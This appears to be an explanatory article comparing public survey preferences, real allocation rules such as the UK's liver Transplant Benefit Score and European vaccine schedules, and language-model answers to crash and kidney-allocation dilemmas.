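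The method may exaggerate the split because it compares every criterion with the same two ratings, those for the lottery and for first come, first served. Suppose two people each score all five criteria between 50 and 60 and the lottery at 10, but one scores first come, first served at 45 and the other at 65. Under the researchers' rule, the first person accepts triage on every criterion and the second accepts it on none, although they differ mainly in one answer. Someone who gave all seven items the same score would also count as wanting no triage. The results are good evidence that people disagree about whether a patient's traits should matter more than the order of arrival, but weaker evidence that they hold extreme views about each trait.

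The "no triage" category combines first come, first served, which many people find fair, with a lottery, which few do. Most of the support for no triage came from people who liked first come, first served. That rule had average ratings of 50 to 66 in the representative samples, compared with 13 to 19 for the lottery.

Keßler and Krumpal's results also show that an average can hide differences between people. Respondents who considered it fair to treat the youngest first gave a 75-year-old a penalty 17.5 points larger than did those who considered it unfair. Even if a single weight for age matched the average, it would be too low for many people in the first group and too high for many in the second.

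The lottery option shows the reverse problem, because its average could suggest a group of lottery supporters that may not exist. Participants chose the lottery for 20.3% of pairs, but 61.6% of them chose it at least once, and those who did used it for only about 1.6 of their five pairs on average. Most people apparently wanted a lottery for certain pairs of patients and not as a general rule. They may have used it when the patients seemed closely matched, like the participants who tossed a coin between two similar newborns.

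### Different reasons for favouring the young

In Chan and colleagues' first survey, 81% of participants listed age as something that should count, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Of their explanations for this, 64% referred to medical considerations such as life expectancy, recovery and quality of life. Only 7% explicitly appealed to something non-medical, such as past contributions to society. Many of these people were probably using age to estimate medical facts they did not have.

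Keßler and Krumpal's participants knew each patient's chance of survival, and age still had a large effect, which suggests they weren't using age only as a sign of who would survive treatment. They may have been counting the years a patient would gain, and they may also have accepted the "fair innings" argument that everyone should have an equal opportunity to reach a normal lifespan. Neither this experiment nor the 20-country survey can separate these motives, because both described priority for younger patients in terms of the years those patients had left. Wilkinson and colleagues' survey gave both patients the same life expectancy, so it is better evidence that fairness matters to some people.

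Age can also stand for a person's role in society. *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value of health gains for children and adults* cites work by Tsuchiya and colleagues, who found that people favoured the young for reasons of fairness but older people for reasons of efficiency. Efficiency arguments often concern what people contribute at different ages, so they do not always favour the youngest.

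Parra-Mujica and colleagues tested whether employment affects how people weigh age by telling some participants whether each person had a job. When both people worked or neither did, one 55-year-old counted as much as just over two 75-year-olds. When only the 55-year-old worked, the figure rose above three. When only the 75-year-old worked, many participants preferred to save the older person. If a survey does not mention employment, people may assume that the younger adult works, and their answers will then overstate how much youth itself matters to them. The same could happen with adults in a crash dilemma who have no stated occupation, and a model that learned only their ages could not correct for it.

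### Who answered the surveys

Awad and colleagues put the 20-country survey's triage questions to representative samples in four of the countries, so the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors can be compared with the public. The visitors gave prognosis scores that were 3 to 11 points higher, but the two main camps were the same in both groups. This makes it less likely that self-selection explains the split over triage. The website's crash results may still be unrepresentative, since visitors could resemble the public on one topic and differ from it on another.

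The other samples also had gaps. Keßler and Krumpal's participants were under 36 on average. Duch and colleagues recruited only people with internet access, overrepresented the better educated in most countries and mainly reached city dwellers in India and Uganda. They adjusted their country results for known differences such as age and education, but could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as an interest in politics. If similar people tend to join online studies everywhere, opinions could look more alike than they are, both across countries and between questions about crashes and ventilators.

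Many of the visitors who answered the triage survey had presumably come to the Moral Machine to judge crashes. Awad and colleagues compared the visitors' triage answers only with those of other people. Matching each visitor's triage answers to their own crash judgments would have tested, in a large sample, whether a person's judgments about crashes carry over to triage.

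## What real allocation rules and algorithms have done

Survey participants choose between a few described patients, but official systems rarely work that way. A health ministry sorts a whole population into groups for vaccination. A transplant service scores the patients on its waiting list when an organ becomes available. The officials who design these systems don't have to state a preference between young and old, because the order follows from the factors they choose to count. Those factors can strongly favour one age group without anyone intending it.

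### Vaccine schedules in 29 countries

Wiśniowska, Żuradzki and Ciszewski, in *Value choices in European COVID-19 vaccination schedules*, compared the official schedules of the 27 European Union members, the UK and Israel as they stood in August 2021. Nearly all the countries began with frontline medical workers and with the staff and residents of nursing homes. Every country also gave priority to older people, and they differed mainly in the age group they started with:

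| First age group | Countries |
|---|---|
| 85 and over | 5 |
| 80 and over | 11 |
| 75 and over | 2 |
| 70 and over | 2 |
| 65 and over | 6 |
| 60 and over | 2 |
| By year of birth, oldest first | 1 |

A person's risk depends on two things:

risk of dying from Covid-19 = chance of infection × chance of death if infected

The chance of death if infected was about 0.06% at age 30, 1% at 60 and 20% at 90, a roughly 350-fold difference between the youngest and oldest of these ages. The schedules relied mostly on this risk and much less on the chance of infection. Only six countries gave priority to grocery workers, and four of those put them last before the general population. Most waiters, bartenders and taxi drivers had no priority anywhere. Twenty countries did not consider crowded housing other than care homes.

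Ignoring the chance of infection when allocating resources could lead to more deaths. In an example from Wiśniowska and colleagues, the virus kills 0.75% of infected people aged 55 to 64 and 2.5% of those aged 65 to 74. If the younger group were more than about 3.3 times as likely to catch it, their overall risk of dying from it would be higher.

Wiśniowska and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the omission. Governments had large studies of how deadly the virus was at each age, but only small ones of how often people in different jobs caught it. Age is also easier to check than occupation, since a waiter may have a second career or be working without papers. But convenience does not explain every choice. Only five countries put people with high-risk conditions such as Down's syndrome or a transplanted organ ahead of those aged 65 to 70, even though these people are easy to identify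 and many of them faced a higher chance of death than many people over 65.

Alberto Giubilini and colleagues objected that the UK's schedule was based on deaths and left out the years of life at stake. Preventing the most deaths doesn't always save the most years of life. Suppose vaccinating 100 people aged 90 prevents ten deaths and each survivor lives another two years, a gain of 20 years. Vaccinating 100 people aged 70 prevents only two deaths, but each survivor lives another 15 years, a gain of 30. For Covid-19, however, Goldstein and colleagues had found that starting with the oldest can achieve both aims. Giubilini and colleagues also wanted schedules to be based partly on quality of life. Wiśniowska and colleagues answer that estimates of quality of life can rest on inaccurate stereotypes, including those about disabled people.

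### Inferring values from official rules

About half of American ventilator triage policies had an age criterion that favoured younger patients, whereas the European vaccine schedules started with the oldest people. Starting with the oldest is compatible with wanting to save the most lives, wanting to save the most years of life, or believing that the people in most danger have the strongest claim. Wiśniowska and colleagues compare these rationales to rival scientific theories that fit the same observations. The difference between the policies therefore does not show that officials valued young people more in intensive care than in vaccination clinics.

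Official rules are weak evidence of what the public thinks about age, and opinion surveys are better evidence, because rules also have to be lawful and workable. Critics argued that age criteria in American treatment policies probably violated federal discrimination law, so a hospital might leave age out even if its doctors and the local public thought it should count. A government might use age alone because people can understand the rule and clinics can apply it quickly. Officials' explanations can help show why they chose a rule, but they aren't always available. Germany published a long justification for its schedule, while Poland published none.

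### The UK's liver score

Until March 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the patient it thought was most in need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, then introduced a national ranking of patients for livers from donors declared brain-dead. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the ranking aims to gain more years of life from the donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

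A working group had compared several ways of ranking patients before recommending a ranking by benefit. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe simulations on patient records in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The simulations ranked people by expected survival without a transplant, by expected survival after one, or by the difference between the two, which is the benefit. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

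The current rules are in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). When a liver becomes available, a computer uses 16 facts about each compatible patient and six about the donor to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The patient with the highest score receives the first offer. The patient's age is one of the 16 facts, but the formula contains no explicit preference for any age. NHS Blood and Transplant measures both survival times only over the next five years, so the formula doesn't count the decades that a young adult could live with a new liver.

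### How a five-year limit changes the order

In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live three more years without a transplant and 35 with one, a gain of 32 years. A 65-year-old would live one more year without a transplant and 12 with one, a gain of 11 years. With a five-year limit, both patients' survival with a transplant counts as five years. The younger patient scores 5 − 3 = 2 and the older patient scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient receives the offer.

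| Limit on the years counted | Score of the 30-year-old | Score of the 65-year-old | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 | 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 7 | 9 | 65-year-old |
| 14 years | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| 20 years | 17 | 11 | 30-year-old |
| No limit | 32 | 11 | 30-year-old |

Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order. As long as both patients would outlive the limit with a transplant, their survival after it counts the same, and their order depends only on who would die sooner without one. In such cases, a formula for ranking patients by benefit ranks the sickest first.

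Records from Scotland's liver transplant unit in Edinburgh show nearly the same pattern in real patients. The table gives median predictions, so the scores do not exactly equal the difference between the other two rows.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days of life in the next five years with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Days of life in the next five years without one | 861 | 263 |
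| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored almost twice as high, and nearly all of the gap came from predictions of how long they would live without a transplant. Yet the two groups were equally ill by the UK's simpler measure of liver disease, which uses a few blood tests. Older people may die sooner at the same level of illness, but short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may also have made the predictions less accurate.

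Measuring survival gains over a longer period does not necessarily put the youngest adults first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had a transplant with patients who did not, over more than 12 years. The average gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. The youngest group lived longest with a transplant but also longest without one. These averages count survival only up to a time limit, so they leave out any gains in later decades. The patients who had transplants may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

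### The dispute over younger patients

According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average under the old system, around 40 days longer than patients over 60. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* put the gap under the new system at 156 days.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recount in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group warned officials of the problem in 2015, saying that a five-year limit would underestimate the years younger patients stood to gain. The developers had chosen five years because data with longer follow-up were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues call this a mismatch between what a model predicts and what its designers want to know. They argue that public discussion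 focused on which facts go into the score, when the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Some evidence supports this. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term after the change, and death rates became similar across age groups. A longer wait is also less dangerous for patients who are likely to survive it. But death rates don't account for the years of life lost, and a patient who dies at 30 usually loses more of them than one who dies at 65.

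The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the years before the change, 10% to 11% of adults joining the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. In later periods, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and the score began at the same time as the move from regional to national lists, so these figures cannot isolate the score's effect.

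### Cancer, hospital stays and a lottery

The original score also contained an error unrelated to the five-year limit. Its designers used separate models, built from different data, for patients with and without liver cancer. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raised the patient's predicted survival without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues report that patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, excluding the period when it was suspended because of the pandemic. A reader of their article cited a reply by Raj and colleagues, who point out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some of these patients lower priority, but it does not justify predicting that cancer prolongs life.

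NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022. The new analysis found that being in hospital significantly predicted survival among patients without cancer, but in May 2023, after committee discussions, the organisation set that factor's weight to zero. A weight in a working score can therefore come from a committee's decision rather than from the data.

The score also covers only some patients. The most urgent cases come first, generally in the order in which they joined the list. People with certain less common conditions, called variant syndromes, have a separate list ordered by waiting time. For each remaining liver, the computer randomly selects the scored list with a 90% chance or the variant list with a 10% chance. In the first seven and a half years, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, 491 of 4,910 livers went to the variant list. Participants in the surveys by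 Awad and colleagues rated lotteries very low, yet the UK has routinely used one to reserve livers for people the score does not rank.

About a quarter of transplants use livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. The UK still offers these livers to centres, where doctors choose the patient. Surgeons can also decline any offer. Patients who were offered livers by name received a median of two offers, and one patient received 34. A liver patient's outcome depends on a series of offers and refusals, unlike in a crash dilemma, where the decision is final.

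### The review of the score

In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities asked for a review of the weight given to age and for quality of life to count. PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease that is often diagnosed in young adults. These patients may be seriously ill for years on the waiting list, so a score based on the risk of death misses much of their suffering.

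An official review committee was already examining the scheme. In *NLOS*, its response to a September 2025 draft, the charity PSC Support welcomed recommendations that the revised score not use age as an unadjusted factor, that it measure need more broadly, and that patients be able to appeal. Narayanan and colleagues had suggested collecting better data, or adjusting the ranking so that recipients' ages matched what society considers fair. They were less keen on removing age, partly because leaving out a sensitive fact often doesn't remove bias.

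The rules that took effect in October 2025 still included age. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported in November that statisticians were studying the likely effects of the recommendations. Manas (2025) then reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that work on implementing its recommendations would begin.

### Women and liver transplants in the United States

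In the United States, the national transplant network ranks liver patients mainly by MELD, a score of how sick they are. Older versions relied partly on creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore less creatinine, so the score could make them look healthier than they were. MELD 3.0 was meant to correct this. HCPLive (2026) reports that women's transplant rates rose relative to men's at first, but the gain did not last.

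Experts interviewed by HCPLive think body size may matter more than sex. Surgeons often decline a liver too large for a small patient, which affects women more often but also very small men. The UK limits its scored list to patients within 20 kilograms of the donor's weight, so size can affect the chance of an offer there too. Changing the score cannot fully remove a disadvantage caused by the physical fit between donor and patient.

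### Problems that crash data could have revealed

Crash data could have given the liver score's designers an early reason to question it. The Moral Machine's respondents strongly favoured the young, so the designers should have asked whether the public would accept a score that, in a simulation, was almost twice as high for older patients as for equally ill younger ones. The Moral Machine launched in 2016, two years before the score came into use. But the patient group's warning came earlier, and it was more useful because it identified the cause.

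Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, said patients thought younger people were treated particularly unfairly because their disease often began at birth or in childhood, while older patients more often became ill through habits such as drinking. Moral Machine respondents favoured pedestrians who obeyed the law, which suggests that many people care about responsibility, but this does not show how they would judge someone with a drinking problem.

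A survey about crashes could not have revealed the faulty cancer predictions, the effect of creatinine or the shortage of livers that fit small patients, because these problems concern medical facts and the data used to estimate them. It also could not show whether a waiter is more likely than a retired person to catch a virus. In the vaccine schedules, simply favoring the young would have misdirected the early doses, as in the earlier example of the planner.

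Suppose NHS Blood and Transplant used crash data to correct the liver score. To bring the median younger patient in Edinburgh level with the median older one, it would have to multiply the younger patient's score by about 1.9. A model fitted to crash choices could supply a ratio between younger and older lives, but that ratio would compare whole lives, whereas the liver score compares days within a five-year period. If respondents spared the young because they had more years ahead, it would be better to count years beyond the five-year limit. Multiplying the score as well would count the same advantage twice. If respondents thought young people had not yet had a fair share of life, a separate weight for age might still be justified even without the five-year limit. The Moral Machine did not ask respondents for their reasons, so its data cannot settle which correction to make.

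## How language models answer crash and allocation questions

The UK's liver score is a published formula, so critics could find its five-year limit and its faulty cancer predictions by examining it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no such formula for choosing between patients. It learns how to continue text by training on a vast collection of writing, and further training shapes its answers. To find out whom a model favours, researchers usually ask it many questions and analyse the answers, as they would with human respondents.

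### The Moral Machine in words

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2). Software generated 50,000 dilemmas, each with two written cases in place of the original pair of pictures. GPT-4 answered only 10,000 of them because of the cost. Takemoto asked the models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", then calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people.

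Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but often more strongly. GPT-4 favoured humans, larger groups and law-abiding pedestrians more strongly than people did. PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often cited fewer deaths, even though it had chosen the option with more. This looks more like a misreading of the dilemma than a preference for saving fewer people.

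Takemoto discarded any answer that did not clearly pick a case. This removed about 5% of the answers from the two GPT models and 20% of those from Llama 2. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never picked a case, so Takemoto left it out. The method cannot detect a preference for treating both groups equally, in either models or human respondents. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models and found that many of the models' preferences were again stronger than human ones.

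### Measuring the distance from human preferences

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, counting different settings of the same model separately. The study combines each configuration's nine effects into a single distance from the human results:

distance = √(sum, over the nine traits, of (model's effect − human effect)²)

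The distance shows how much a model differs from people overall, but not which traits account for the difference. For example, a model that matched people on eight traits but had an effect of 0.19 for age, instead of 0.49, would have a distance of 0.30. So would a model that differed from people by 0.10 on each of the nine traits.

The human effects from the Moral Machine give some points of comparison. The models in this table are invented.

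| Model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Has the same effects as people | 0 |
| Ignores age but otherwise matches people | 0.49 |
| Answers at random | 1.07 |
| Always sides with the human majority on species, number, age, status, fitness and gender, and ignores everything else | 1.65 |

The last model is further from people than one that answers at random, even though it always takes the majority's side on six traits. For example, people only slightly favoured women, but this model would spare them every time. A model is therefore close to people only if it matches how divided they are as well as which side most of them take.

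### Larger models and longer reasoning

The models in the 2026 study had between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models tended to be closer to people:

distance is proportional to (number of parameters)^−0.10

Takemoto's fitted results imply that the distance between a model's answers and people's falls by about 21% with each tenfold increase in parameters, from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to 0.7 at 1,000 billion. Random answers would give a distance of 1.07, so small models were typically further from people than chance, and even the largest were a long way from a match. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

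Some models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking. This brought small models' answers considerably closer to people's but made less difference for large models. The fitted results imply that it reduced the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion. Newer models were no closer to people after Takemoto accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

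Larger models also tend to have more computing power and better training, so size itself may not be the cause. The sizes of the commercial models were estimates. The target was also a worldwide average, and a model can move closer to it while moving away from a particular country's average. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) notes that Japan's effect for saving more people was 0.374, the weakest of 130 countries, compared with 0.51 worldwide.

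### When the labels change the answer

A more basic objection is that some of these preferences may come from how the researchers formatted the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's original test with Llama 2 and got nearly identical results. They then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", leaving the dilemmas unchanged. Almost all the model's preferences reversed, because it now nearly always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

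A model that tends to choose one label can appear to have a moral preference if the traits are unevenly spread between the labels, as they were in Takemoto's dilemmas. Suppose the younger group survives in Case 1 in 60% of the dilemmas about age. A model that always answered "Case 1" would spare the young 60% of the time and the old 40%, an apparent effect of 0.20, while ignoring age. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, some models showed no significant preference on several traits. Small changes in the prompt could alter the preferences of every model they tested, although the models did well when one option was clearly better.

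The 2026 study used Takemoto's earlier prompts and procedure, so the same objection applies to it. Larger models' answers may be closer to people's partly because labels affect them less. Presenting every dilemma in both orders, and with more than one set of labels, would show how much of the improvement comes from how the models respond to the traits themselves.

### Choosing between kidney patients

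*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to these tests for allocation decisions. It gave models questions that people had already answered in earlier studies, each describing two patients who needed the same kidney. In the first experiment, the patients could differ in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many people depended on them. Nine of the 14 questions varied only one of these traits, and the other five set traits against each other. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

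When only one trait differed, the models generally agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They did not reliably agree about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from the human pattern when age or drinking also differed. The Moral Machine did not cover dependents, so a model could match people on every crash trait and still differ from them on this one.

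The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority choice, while a model departed from its own usual choice in only 0.24% to 6.19% of its answers. The two figures measure different things, since people's answers vary largely because individuals disagree, while a model's variation comes from asking the same system repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the comparison is still relevant because a hospital might consult one model many times. If 83% of people favour one patient and 17% the other, the answers of a model that always picks the first would not show that people disagree.

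### How the models combined traits

A second experiment used eight types of patient: young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants compared every type with every other. They tended to give age more weight than drinking, but could still choose an older patient when the younger one drank frequently and had skin cancer in remission. Many models gave drinking more weight than age. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other traits, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the patient who drank less often.

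This resembles alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Such a model can agree with people on each trait separately and still disagree when the traits conflict. In a third set of questions, the models matched people in easy cases, where usually more than 90% of people agreed, but in several contested cases most models chose a different patient than most people did. The models gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and to hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

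Dickerson and colleagues also repeated the first experiment, adding the option of flipping a coin. The models chose it much less often than people did, and most hardly chose it. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall, although it affected some models more than others.

### Training on a few thousand human choices

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four freely available models on the choices of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of kidney patients. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, correctly predicted 58.0% of the test choices before fine-tuning and 76.7% after. The other three improved by 15 to 17 percentage points.

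A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of questions about their traits, reached 77.6% with the same data. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned roughly as much as the tree about the effects of three traits. None of the models had information about whose choice it was predicting, so none could predict everyone's choices correctly when people disagreed. In a separate test, the researchers included examples of a person's choices in the prompt, but the models could not infer that person's preferences.

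Coin flips were harder to learn. Before fine-tuning, these four models never chose the coin, and afterwards they chose it often but in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A model can therefore come close to the overall rate of indecision without learning which cases people find hard. This may be partly because people do not always give the same answer when they see the same kidney question twice.

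### Blaming patients without giving them lower priority

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) examined whether models that hold a patient responsible for an illness also give that patient lower priority. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. In the scenarios, Patient B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly, and Patient A did not. The scenarios and the human answers came from an earlier study of people.

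In the first set of scenarios, the doctors had already given Patient A the kidney because of Patient B's behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. The models rated Patient B's responsibility for the disease at 3.76 on average, and people rated it at 3.94. The models with reasoning turned on matched people closely on both questions.

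In a second set of scenarios, people and language models decided whether the kidney should go to Patient A, Patient B, or one of them at random. Patient B had given up the behaviour, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as Patient A. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the remaining 29% or so chose random allocation. The models chose random allocation in 82.6% of their answers. They also agreed more strongly than people did that deciding based on Patient B's behaviour would be unfair (5.6 versus 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7).

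The near-identical averages of 4.43 and 4.42 come from scenarios in which no one allocated a kidney. In the kidney scenarios, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89 out of 7, well below the human average of 5.17. Much of that difference came from cases in which Patient B could not have known the risk, which lowered the models' ratings much more than people's. In those cases, the models chose Patient A 7.5% of the time. When Patient B did know the risk, the models' average rating was 5.07, close to the human figure, yet they still chose Patient A only 24.2% of the time. This is better evidence of a gap between judging and allocating, because both answers concern the same patient.

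Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning or written explanations of five model configurations. In 279 cases, the model gave blame low priority even though it had identified it, rating Patient B highly responsible and then choosing at random. In 97% of these cases, the text mentioned the responsibility and cited fairness as a reason to set it aside. However, the researchers classified the texts by keyword search, and a model's text may not reveal what caused its answer. Llama 4 Scout was an exception to the pattern and almost always chose Patient A.

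It is not clearly a moral mistake either. Participants in the UK ventilator survey disagreed about whether responsibility for catching Covid-19 should count against a patient. Answers from one of these models could mislead a hospital that wanted to know what most people would choose, but they might suit a hospital that wanted to keep blame out of its decisions.

### Why one study found few random choices and the other found many

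Both kidney studies offered a random choice, and all three researchers on the second study also worked on the first. The questions differed in almost every other way, so the seemingly contradictory results may not conflict.

| | Who Gets the Kidney? | The Judgment-Consequence Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Twelve, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
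| Differences between patients | Age, drinking and dependents | One unhealthy behaviour, now stopped |
| Prospects after a transplant | Not stated in the coin-flip experiment | The same for both patients |
| Other questions | None | Fairness, responsibility and fault |
| Random choices | Rare | 82.6% |

Hosseini and colleagues think the contrast is mostly due to differences between the patients in the two studies. In the first study, a model could favour a younger patient because they had more years ahead, or a lighter drinker because drinking might harm the new kidney. The second study removed the medical reasons for considering drinking, so blame was the only reason left. People also randomise more when patients are similar, as they did in the earlier choice between two newborns. But the patients in the second study were just as similar for people as for models, and most people still chose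 Patient A.

The wording of the random option explains little of how often models choose it. Hosseini and colleagues tested four wordings on five of the models. The models chose the option in 79.3% of answers when it was worded "decide randomly" and in 73.5% when it was "flip a coin". The share fell to 59.1% for "decline to choose", which does not guarantee the patients an equal chance.

The conversation format mattered more. In the main experiment, each model answered many similar scenarios in one conversation. When every question came in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%, which shows that part of the headline figure depended on the earlier questions and answers. The first study also used continuous conversations, so the format cannot explain why its models randomised so rarely.

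Changes in the models are harder to rule out because only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies. A direct test would ask the newer models the first study's question about two patients who differ only in drinking, then repeat it with a sentence saying that both have the same prospects. If random choices became common only with that sentence, the difference in patients would explain why the studies' results differ. If they were common without it, the models would have changed.

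### Biases in models' moral advice

The two kidney studies show that models can differ from people in which factors they treat as relevant. Models' answers can also change with details that should not matter. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked several models to make or advise on moral decisions. In their first experiment, they compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people.

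The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting, even when both lead to the same outcome. Their advice also depended on whether the question was worded so that "yes" or "no" meant acting. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases remained strong in more everyday dilemmas, where human participants did not show them.

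Such biases could affect ventilator decisions more than crash decisions. A model that leans towards "no" would advise against disconnecting an older patient to save a younger one if asked whether a doctor should do so. It might also advise against leaving the older patient connected if asked about that instead. The Moral Machine prompts avoid this problem because the model chooses between two cases, though the cases' labels could still affect its choice. A model that did well on these prompts could still give contradictory advice about withdrawing treatment.

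*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that models' answers also depend on whose view they are asked to give. The paper tested six models on whether a witness should report a crime, in scenarios where the culprit ranged from a stranger to a family member. The models nearly always answered that reporting was right, but much less often that people do report, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. Their answers about what they would do themselves mostly matched their answers about what was right. A hospital would therefore need to decide whether to ask a model for a recommendation or for a prediction of what the public would choose, because the two answers might differ.

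Some human framing effects also appear in models. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early versions of GPT-3.5, like people, approved of a sacrifice more readily when it was impersonal, as in Switch, than when it was personal, as in Footbridge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models, like people, rate someone's character more highly after learning that the person has been wronged. On a nine-point scale, ratings rose by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, close to the human figure, and by 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither experiment compared identified victims with statistical ones, so they do not show whether naming a patient would change a model's choice the way it changed people's choices in Ritov and Garcia's experiments.

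### A triage test with correct answers

Preference studies have no correct answers to score models against, but emergency triage has established rules. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) builds a benchmark from mass-casualty cases for which medical professionals had designed clear solutions. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which the model plays an emergency doctor after a bomb explodes at a football stadium. The model must place each patient in one of four categories: minor injuries, treatment that can wait, treatment needed within an hour, or dead or unlikely to survive.

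Most models consistently did better than random guessing, and more capable models generally scored higher. Prompts designed to mislead the models lowered their scores, but not to the level of guessing. The models did best with neutral or factual instructions, although reminders about ethics had improved results on other tests of machine ethics.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether models can apply a medical triage rule, which requires facts about breathing, circulation and the likely course of an injury. Moral Machine scenarios include none of these facts. The triage test had no choices between two patients with the same medical needs, so a high score would not show that a model shares the public's views about age, dependents or blame.

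### Whether agreement about crashes predicts agreement about allocation

Testing whether judgments about crashes carry over to allocation requires asking the same models both kinds of question. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* comes close. It gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet trolley problems and dilemmas about intensive care and ventilators, in the same words people had been given. But two models are too few to show whether models closer to people on one kind of question are also closer on the other. Any two points lie on a straight line, so two models that differed on both measures would always appear perfectly correlated.

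None of these studies shows that models that agree with people about crashes also agree with them about allocation, and some evidence suggests they may not. In Takemoto's 2026 study, reasoning brought models closer to people's crash preferences. In the blame study, reasoning brought models' responsibility ratings closer to people's but moved their allocations further away. Models tested both ways chose to allocate at random 81.5% of the time without reasoning and 88.0% with it, compared with about 29% for people. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and the crash questions had no random option. A model could have matched people's crash choices only because it couldn't choose equal chances.

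Researchers could test this better by giving the 75 configurations from the crash study a set of kidney questions, with and without a random option, and measuring how closely each one's answers match people's on both crashes and kidneys. They would also need to compare models of similar size. Larger models' crash answers are closer to people's, and more capable models do better at triage, so the two scores could rise together even without a specific link between crash and allocation judgments.

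Researchers could extend the fine-tuning experiment by training Qwen 3 14B on human crash choices and testing how well it predicts the kidney choices that Dickerson and colleagues used. The model predicted 58.0% of those choices correctly without fine-tuning and 76.7% after fine-tuning on kidney choices, so the test would show how much of that 18.7-point gain crash data could provide. Of the three traits in the kidney questions, the Moral Machine varied only age, so the model would have to learn about drinking and dependents from other data.

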